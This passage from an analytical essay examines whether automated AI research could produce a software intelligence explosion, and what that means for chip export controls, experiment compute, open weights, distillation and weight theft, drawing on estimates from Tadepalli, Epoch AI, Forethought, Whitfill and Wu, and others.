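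That looks well above one, but the estimate of how work is spread across long tasks relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour, capability returns fall to about 1.4.

To allow for this uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of input values from plausible ranges. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency growth prevented an explosion.

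The 49% is the share of combinations that meet both conditions within ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion, and different reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. The model leaves out experiment compute, which might limit progress before AI labour does, and it does not cover the case where AI can do every research task.

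His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is somewhat better supported, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency growth also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, more than all the other inputs combined.

### What this implies for chips

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on how many chips a developer has. If software improved in the same way for a developer with a thousand chips and one with a million, either both would have an explosion or neither would. In this model, limiting a rival's chips can delay an explosion but not prevent it.

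The delay could still be long. In the equation for fully automated research, the stock of chips multiplies the pace by Z^λ at every stage. A rival that starts from the same software as the leader but has a tenth of the chips makes the same series of improvements more slowly. If the leader needs one year to reach a given software quality, the rival needs a little over three years when λ is 0.5 and two years when it is 0.3. It would need 25 years if λ were 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues use.

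Chip controls are hard to judge because the effect of more chips depends on λ alone, and measuring λ is harder than determining whether an explosion is possible. Tadepalli can estimate his two returns from historical growth rates, but λ appears in those rates only in combination with the other exponents.

Chips also matter much less while people still do an important share of the work. Suppose a rival has AI labour equal to 100 times its human researchers, and controls take away 90% of its chips. According to the table, it would lose about a fifth of its research output if AI can do half the tasks, and more than four-fifths if AI can do 90% of them. If Tadepalli is right, controls on aggregate compute would do little to slow AI research today but become much more effective as automation advanced.

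Tadepalli himself suggests targeting efficiency instead. Cutting efficiency returns by about 6% from his central estimate would bring them down to one and rule out an explosion in his model, however fast capability improved. If returns are at the top of his interval, the cut would have to be about 60%. A government would probably also struggle to limit efficiency gains, because they are mostly ideas and code.

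### Efficiency gains as a substitute for chips

A developer that triples its efficiency can do the same work with a third of the chips, so better software is an obvious response to chip controls. Tadepalli's preferred estimate is that software improvements have cut the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leader's chips could match the leader's present AI workforce in about two years. Across the interval, the time ranges from a little over one year to more than five.

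But if the leader makes the same improvements, it still has ten times the effective compute two years later. Efficiency improvements let a developer with few chips reach a fixed goal, such as having enough AI researchers to automate most of its work. They close the gap with the leader only if that developer improves faster or can copy the leader's improvements.

A developer short of chips may also get less out of some improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on the size of the training run. The rest came from changes that help more in larger runs, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

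Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which training compute caps the gains from better algorithms. A developer that stopped adding compute would eventually stop making progress, however many good ideas its AI researchers had. The real penalty for a developer with fewer chips is probably much smaller. One with a tenth of the leader's compute still trains far larger models than anyone did in 2012, so it should get most of the benefit of algorithmic changes since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

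They also suggest that improvements may favour large runs because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A country under strict chip controls would have the same incentive, although nobody knows how many such methods exist.

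A developer can reduce the compute needed to run an AI by training a small model for longer than usual or by distilling a larger model into it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in inference compute achieved this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Efficiency is therefore a better substitute for chips if a developer can obtain an efficient model that someone else has trained.

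### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself yet

Tadepalli asks whether long-run trends in efficiency and capability are fast enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues had asked in September whether AI was already helping research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people, and their rough answer was no.

The argument relies on a feedback loop between research effort and model capability. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency takes about a doubling of effort. Each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires about 15% more effort for each point.

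Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the productivity gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did little or nothing to raise engineers' productivity at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably further below the threshold. They add that the return appears to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

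Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would require roughly a tenfold gain in research effort. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic staff later reported to METR would just exceed that, but they were using a newer internal model. If that model scores even a few points higher than Opus 4.8, the required gain is again larger than the reported one. Research effort also includes experiments, so an individual's productivity is only one part of it.

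Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold. But they argue, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that newer systems are probably getting close. They offer no calculation to support this, though the reported gains have been growing.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating how much additional agents contribute today from the share of its research budget that a developer spends on running them, assuming it divides the budget sensibly. At a 10% share, doubling the number of agents would increase research effort by only about 7%, and progress by less than that if λ is below one. They found no public data on this share. They note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but we can't tell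 from that figure how large the proportion had become.

Running AI researchers would need to take up a very large share of all research spending to sustain the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange rate between the quality of researchers and their number. At that rate, one more point on the capability index would add 15% to research effort only if the share were at least half. The exchange rate is one of the weakest numbers in their analysis, so the result is only a rough guide.

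More direct evidence comes from a METR experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the return on more inference compute falls quickly once agents have found the easy improvements. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and METR has not shown that the same pattern holds for AI research in general.

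## Whether experiments are the tighter limit

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show when additional copies would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If that happens early in the automation of research, a developer should worry more about chips for experiments than about chips to run the AI researchers.

### How low the ceiling could be

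More research labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Researchers with plenty of time can choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, and stop a run as soon as it looks unpromising. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between experiments and research labour, again written σ. (Tadepalli's σ compares research tasks with one another, so his value of 0.61 doesn't carry over.) Economists often use this formula for two inputs:

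F = [aE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and a is the weight on experiments. If we measure E and L as multiples of their present levels, F starts at one.

If experiment compute stays fixed, research effort can still grow without limit as labour grows when σ is above one, but it has a ceiling when σ is below one. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, for example, an unlimited number of researchers would only double research effort.

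Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have borrowed values of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, progress could never exceed about six times its present pace without more chips, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Other economic estimates imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times the present pace.

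Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Firms also tend to substitute one input for another more easily in the long run, once they have reorganised around the cheaper one, and fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.

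Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and one, which puts the ceiling at at least about 30 times the present pace. That guess relies heavily on judgements about what abundant research labour could do, informed by conversations with AI researchers. But Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

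In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland offer a thought experiment against a low ceiling on how much automated researchers could speed up progress. They describe an AI company with the same compute as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. If this company would make much less progress than today's leaders, they argue, then a company with many fast automated researchers should make much more.

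This doesn't settle the matter, because under the formula a shortage of researchers can slow progress a lot even where a surplus would speed it up very little. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, a company with a tenth of the researchers would make 18% as much progress, while a company with ten times as many would make only 1.8 times as much.

A better argument against the ceiling is that improved software reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train twice as many test models of a given quality on the same chips. The number of experiments can therefore grow while the stock of chips stays fixed.

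This helps much less if useful experiments have to stay close in size to the largest training run. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress doesn't appear to have slowed.

### What developers' choices suggest

The only direct estimates of σ for AI research come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that humans did all the research labour in this period.

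Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose researchers' wages rise while compute gets cheaper. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use much more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it will change the mix very little. The relationship they estimate is:

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

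In this basic model, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. That would make experiments and researchers strong substitutes, and there would be no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which experiments have to grow along with training runs. They replaced research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing unless the company could also run more frontier-scale experiments.

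Both results follow from the same facts. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. In the basic model, this looks like companies switching to the cheaper input. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If companies needed those experiments, they had to buy more compute per employee to keep up, so the increase isn't evidence either way about whether chips can replace people.

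Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu used total headcount because they had no separate figures for research staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Their weakest numbers are for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-scale experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

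The basic model's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculated prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but a value below one would bring back the ceiling. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they estimated σ at 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be above or below one.

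The difference matters a great deal in Whitfill and Wu's theory. If σ is below one and the stock of chips is fixed, an explosion would require software improvements to become easier to find as software got better. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### How large the experiments need to be

If researchers can make important discoveries in small experiments, the frontier-scale model is probably too pessimistic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers published unusually full details of their training. For each innovation, it estimates how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

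Many of the experiments were tiny by current standards. Those in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

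Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A limit of either eight H100s or the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that such limits would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow such progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

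Barnett's evidence supports the claim about single innovations better than the one about export controls. The figures cover only experiments reported in successful papers. They leave out failed ideas, early trials and later tests at larger scale, and Barnett notes that the real totals were higher. A country might have enough chips for any one experiment but too few to run thousands at once. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so past compute use can also overstate what an innovation requires.

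The number of experiments a developer can run at once becomes the main constraint when its automated staff is very large. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it had used all of them for experiments that needed eight H100s each, it could have run more than 200,000 at once, enough for each of the 145,000 copies in the earlier illustration to have its own.

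But experiments are getting bigger. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the number of operations had grown about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will require about 1,000 H100s. The same 1.7 million chips could then run only 1,700 experiments at a time, or one for every 85 copies. Most copies would have to wait, share experiments or find work that didn't require any.

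Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although a few account for most of the gains. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most valuable advances depend on large amounts of compute. His team tested several innovations on a 165-million-parameter model, and three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5. By contrast, he credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models and thinks compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the cumulative benefit.

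A user of the forum LessWrong pointed out in a reply to Josephson that an innovation's benefits can grow with scale even if researchers discover it in a small experiment. According to the reply, the three largest advances in his study all first appeared in experiments of about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of a current frontier training run. The main benefit of one of them, multi-query attention, is that it reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text. Josephson's team couldn't detect this benefit because they measured only how well models learned during training.

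σ depends on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, so this is at least sometimes possible. But the three examples in the reply may be unrepresentative, as its writer acknowledges, because very large improvements are easier to notice in a small experiment. The smaller gains that make up much of a developer's daily work could require larger experiments to distinguish from noise.

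Josephson also responds to Forethought's point about the shrinking number of near-frontier experiments. Leading companies now consider experiments small if they use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been very large a few years ago. Progress may have continued because these experiments kept growing, even as they became smaller relative to the largest run. If so, developers can make progress without testing every idea near the frontier, but they still need more experiment compute every year.

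### How developers divide their compute

Developers have an incentive to divide their chips well, so their choices are useful evidence about which use limits them. But the public data don't separate the uses very clearly.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for its users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

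Final training runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers with much smaller budgets. Using documents from the companies' stock market listings, Denain and Wu estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the operations performed was probably higher than their share of spending.

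These figures support paying attention to more than the largest training run. They also cast doubt on the ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data, because OpenAI appears to have spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs, rather than a third as much. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between research and training. The estimates of σ wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor in every year, but they could change a lot if the actual ratio rose or fell over the decade.

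In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that split still held at the end of the year, about 850,000 H100-equivalents were available for research and development. This total covers training, synthetic data, experiments and the company's own use of agents, but no developer has published a full breakdown.

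OpenAI's August 2026 figures on its researchers' use of inference allow a rough guess at how much of its compute goes to running agents for them. Suppose 2,000 researchers averaged $3,000 a day, well above the reported median because the heaviest users spend so much more. That would be about $2.2 billion a year, or 4% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The number of researchers and the average are assumptions, and OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its prices. Still, OpenAI probably used only a small part of its compute to run agents for its own researchers, even though it was adopting agents rapidly.

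Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* gives the most detailed forecast, dividing a leading company's compute into six uses. His figures for 2024 are estimates for OpenAI.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
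| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Even after AI has taken over research in Dean's scenario, the company uses nearly six times as much compute for experiments as for running AI researchers. Dean keeps the researchers' share at 6% because a higher share would leave too little compute to test their ideas. Since the company's stock of chips keeps growing, 6% is still about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Experiments get about 5.3 million, or roughly nine for each of the 600,000 AI researcher copies he projects. That is close to the eight-H100 limit under which about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible.

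Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast", and his figures for 2024 don't fit Epoch AI's later estimates very well. He assigns 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models took about 7% of the company's total compute spending. Dean's category is broader and could include runs that never led to a release, but he probably underestimated how much compute OpenAI was already using for experiments. The table is best read as an illustration of his reasoning about 2027, which assumes that researchers can't easily replace experiments.

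### The best way to divide the chips

The formula for research effort can show when Dean's reasoning is right. Suppose that AI does all the research and a developer can use each research chip either for experiments or to run AI researchers. Let I be the inference compute that runs AI researchers and ν the amount of research labour each unit of it supplies, so that L = νI. The developer gets the most research when moving one more chip in either direction would make no difference. That happens when:

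I/E = ((1−a)/a)^σ × ν^(σ−1)

Let a be 0.5 and start with ν at one. The best division of compute between AI researchers and experiments is then half and half, whatever the value of σ. Now suppose software improvements make running AI researchers 100 times more efficient, while experiments take as much compute as before. The table shows how the developer should respond and how much more research it gets from the same chips.

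| σ | Share of chips that run AI researchers | Research effort, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times |
| 0.71 | 21% | 4.9 times |
| 0.83 | 32% | 6.5 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 99% | about 50 times |

If σ is below one, a developer should give its AI researchers fewer chips as they become more efficient, and use the freed chips for experiments. A small share of the compute already supplies more labour than the experiments can use. If σ is above one, the developer should move chips from experiments to the AI researchers, because their extra labour can make up for running very few experiments.

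Dean's forecast follows the first pattern. His ratio of inference to experiment compute falls from 4:6 in 2026 to 6:35 in late 2027, while AI researchers become far more efficient. With equal weights and ν at 100, the rule gives the later ratio when σ is about 0.62. He didn't derive his shares from the rule, so this is only a rough estimate of the σ they imply.

The result depends on how much more efficient the researchers become relative to the experiments. If the same software improvements also made experiments 100 times more efficient, the best division would stay at half and half for any σ. It therefore matters whether experiments have to grow with the largest training run. A developer that uses every gain in training efficiency to train a better model, and needs experiments of a similar size, can't run more experiments than before.

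The best division also shows how much research effort a developer would lose from a small cut to either kind of compute if it couldn't reassign other chips to make up for it. When σ is 0.5, losing a tenth of its inference compute would reduce its research effort by about 1%, while losing a tenth of its experiment compute would reduce it by about 9%. When σ is 2, nearly all the reduction would come from the loss of inference compute.

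So inference compute matters more than experiment compute only if σ is above one, at least with equal weights and rapidly improving AI researchers. Some of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are above one and some are below. The other evidence somewhat favours experiments as the tighter limit. Forethought argues against a hard bottleneck, but its preferred range for σ is at or just below one. Developers also appear to spend far more on the rest of their research and development than on running agents for their researchers. Present spending is weak evidence about the future, though, because today's agents can't do much of a researcher's work.

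### Why total compute can still matter

A developer needs more chips whether it is short of experiments or of AI researchers. In the formula, doubling the stock of chips doubles research effort for every value of the elasticity σ, as long as AI does all the research and the developer divides its chips between the two uses in the best way. The best division depends on σ.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Josephson's article roughly estimates how much chip controls could slow algorithmic progress. If a developer lost four-fifths of its compute, the commenter expects its progress to slow by a factor of about 2 with today's human researchers and about 3.5 with fully automated research. The slowdown would be larger with automation because the developer would lose AI researchers as well as experiments.

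The estimate assumes that σ is one, so the formula raises each of the two inputs to a power and multiplies the results. The commenter gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.5, so a fivefold cut slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. Research labour also has an exponent of 0.5, but the commenter halves it to allow for duplicated work, because the cut reduces the number of copies and not their speed. This slows progress by a further factor of 5^0.25, or 1.5. Together, the two effects make progress 3.3 times slower, which the commenter rounds up to 3.5 because experiments might matter more once research is automated.

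These exponents are informed guesses, although the commenter got similar results from survey answers collected for *AI 2027*. On these numbers, most of the slowdown comes from the loss of experiments, and controls look more effective than they do in a calculation that counts only AI researchers. With an exponent of 0.75, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about 5.6 years to match one year of the leader's progress. The growth equation for fully automated research, with λ at 0.5, gave a little over three years.

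Total compute could matter more than the largest training run even if AI never did any research. In the earlier example, one developer has a million chips and the other has 150,000, and each uses 100,000 for a training run. During that run, the larger developer can use its remaining 900,000 chips for nine experiments of the same size, while the smaller one has enough left for half of one.

The larger developer would lose much of this advantage if it used its extra chips for a bigger training run. A developer that doubles both its total compute and the size of its training run can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. If progress depends on such experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale model, the extra chips would produce a better model but would not speed up algorithmic research. Research would speed up only if compute for experiments grew faster than the training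 runs.

These results assume a developer that can move its chips freely between uses, so they apply to a company or a single research programme rather than to every chip in a country. They also affect which restrictions would be worth having. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a rival has divided its chips in the best way. A rule that halved its capacity to run AI researchers but left its experiments alone would reduce its research effort by only about 8%, even before it moved any chips to compensate. Halving all its research compute would halve its research effort.

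## Whether a frontier training run is still the entry condition

More chips let a developer run more AI researchers, but those researchers are only useful if the model behind them can do research. So far, the most capable models have all come from frontier training runs. If a rival still needs a frontier run, a government could hold the rival back by blocking it, even if the rival had plenty of chips in smaller clusters.

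### Heim's argument

Heim's 2025 commentary for RAND gives the main reason to doubt that blocking a single run would achieve much. His argument has four steps:

1. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.
2. A country with far less compute can therefore set aside enough to match the best American model.
3. It can't match the number of "virtual employees" that the United States can run, because that number depends on total compute.
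4. Virtual employees can work in many fields, including AI research, so total compute matters more than having the best model.

Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units or try out as many other products.

Epoch AI's spending estimates support the claim that training takes a small share of compute. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. But a company with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would have needed almost three-quarters of its own budget for the same runs. The share would be smaller for a country with a tenth of America's compute. If OpenAI had a fifth of all American AI compute, to take a round number, those runs would have used about 1.5% of the national total. The other country could have matched them with about 15% of its own compute, provided that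 one developer could use that much.

The final training run is also only part of a model's cost. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, compares training to a chemical experiment in which a company tries many mixtures and discards most of them. A follower can skip some of these trials because it knows what is possible. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses spending by MiniMax and Z.ai to argue that followers still have to pay for many experiments.

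Heim expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025, but they didn't, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Chinese developers came closest in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, concluded that Moonshot was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic using far fewer resources. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

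Heim was too optimistic about parity but right that a developer can get close with a much smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is eleven times higher. K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. If training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, ordinary progress over that period would explain only about a 1.5-fold difference in compute. The rest must come from other sources, such as copying American methods or training on American models' output, or from errors in the estimates.

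Heim also said his argument might weaken over time, because if training runs keep growing, a country with weaker chips needs ever larger clusters to keep up. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. The larger cluster would use more energy, and its engineers would have to spread the work over three times as many chips.

### The case for a threshold

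The opposing argument is that a developer gains nothing from running more copies of a model that can't do the work. On this view, total compute matters only to developers that have completed a frontier training run.

To separate the effect of the chips from that of the model, suppose that two developers have identical weights but one has ten times as many chips. Neither has an advantage from its training run, so any difference between them comes from total compute. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do 90% of research tasks and the two developers have AI labour equal to 10 and 100 times their human staff, the smaller one produces 11 times as much research as its staff would alone and the larger one 68 times as much.

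If only the developer with fewer chips has a model that can do research, it still produces 11 times as much as its staff would alone, while the larger developer produces only what its human researchers can. More chips, even a thousand times as many, would not give the larger developer any AI researchers. It could use the extra chips for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, but it would need a better AI model to automate any research.

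Real models differ by degree, so a large enough advantage in chips can sometimes make up for a weaker model. If the larger developer's model could do half of the research tasks, that developer would produce 5.5 times as much research as its staff would alone, but only half as much as the smaller developer. If its model could do about 64% of the tasks, the two developers would produce the same amount.

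China is at a disadvantage in both chips and models. Suppose a Chinese developer has the smaller stock of chips and a model that can do half the tasks. By the same figures, it would gain more from an American model that can do 90% of them than from a tenfold increase in chips. With that model, additional chips would be far more valuable to it. A rival therefore has more to gain from weights than from compute until its model passes the threshold, after which the order reverses.

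How much a threshold helps the leader also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the developer with fewer chips has the only research-capable model for six months, until its larger competitor obtains an equally capable one. With λ at 0.5, the smaller developer makes about 20 months of progress at the old human pace in that time, while the larger one makes six months of progress. But the larger developer then progresses so much faster that it catches up in about three months. This calculation holds the models' abilities fixed. If the smaller developer used its head start to build a better model, it could stay ahead for longer.

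Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, or whether there is a single one. METR found in November 2026 that people still controlled research at Anthropic, so even the leading developers probably haven't reached the point where AI can do most of it. But a rival only needs a model good enough for research, not the best in the world. Better algorithms make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach each year, so a rival that can't afford a training run when the leader does it may be able to a year or two later.

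### Open weights

A developer can skip the training run if someone else publishes the weights of a good enough model. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Its tests included two benchmarks whose questions are not public. Developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks, which could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag also varies over time, and the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that it moves in cycles, as one frontier company makes an advance and others then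 work out how to reproduce it.

We can roughly convert the 8-point gap into a number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues cited estimates that each point on the index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, a developer using the best open model would need between 3 and 11 times as many copies to do as much research as one using the best closed model. The estimates are out of date, and if the threshold argument is right, no such exchange rate exists. But they suggest that a lag of only four months could reduce a developer's research output as much as losing most of its chips would.

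The lag may also be longer for AI research than for other uses. Epoch AI measures the lag between models that people outside the company can test, but developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a more capable internal model when METR interviewed them. If a developer used such a model for research for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would mean a lag of seven months for AI research.

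Someone still has to train the open models, and the strongest ones in Epoch AI's data from spring 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. A small Chinese company can use their weights without a training run of its own, but China as a country still has to do the training. If the United States stopped Moonshot and Z.ai from training new models, the best open weights would probably fall further behind the frontier. Companies can also change their minds about publishing weights, as Meta has done more than once.

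### Distillation

A developer can also save on training by distilling a competitor's stronger model, even if it can collect only that model's answers. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, a former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that the result of one expensive query could be reused. An American company pays for the compute that answers a hard question, and a Chinese team can then train on that answer repeatedly.

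Distillation can require little data. In one of the projects that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

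Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's best guess is that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, the company with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would need about a quarter of its own budget, instead of three-quarters, to match OpenAI's final runs.

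People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A joint report involving the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects thought distillation had contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, and Moonshot credits changes to the model's design. Settling the question would require comparing the same model trained with and without American output, which none of these sources could do.

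The more serious limit for AI research is that a developer can only distil from a model it can use. If the first model able to automate research stays inside the company that built it, competitors can't collect its answers to train on. Epoch AI adds that distillation probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer short of compute would still need chips for that.

### Theft and the cost of running a model

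Stealing weights would avoid both problems. The thief would have an exact copy of the leader's model, even if the leader had never released it. A rival that had no research-capable model would then have the same one as the leader, but fewer chips.

Ord argues that stealing a model's weights would be worth less if the model needs a great deal of compute to run. He considers a case in which training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5, and developers improve performance by using 100 times as much compute each time they run a model. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference. The same applies to anyone who downloads open weights, so access to compute would matter more.

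A thief with a tenth of the chips in the earlier illustration could run an automated research staff of 14,500 copies, more than the frontier AI companies' combined staff. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute to reason well enough for research, the thief could run only 145 copies and the leader 1,450.

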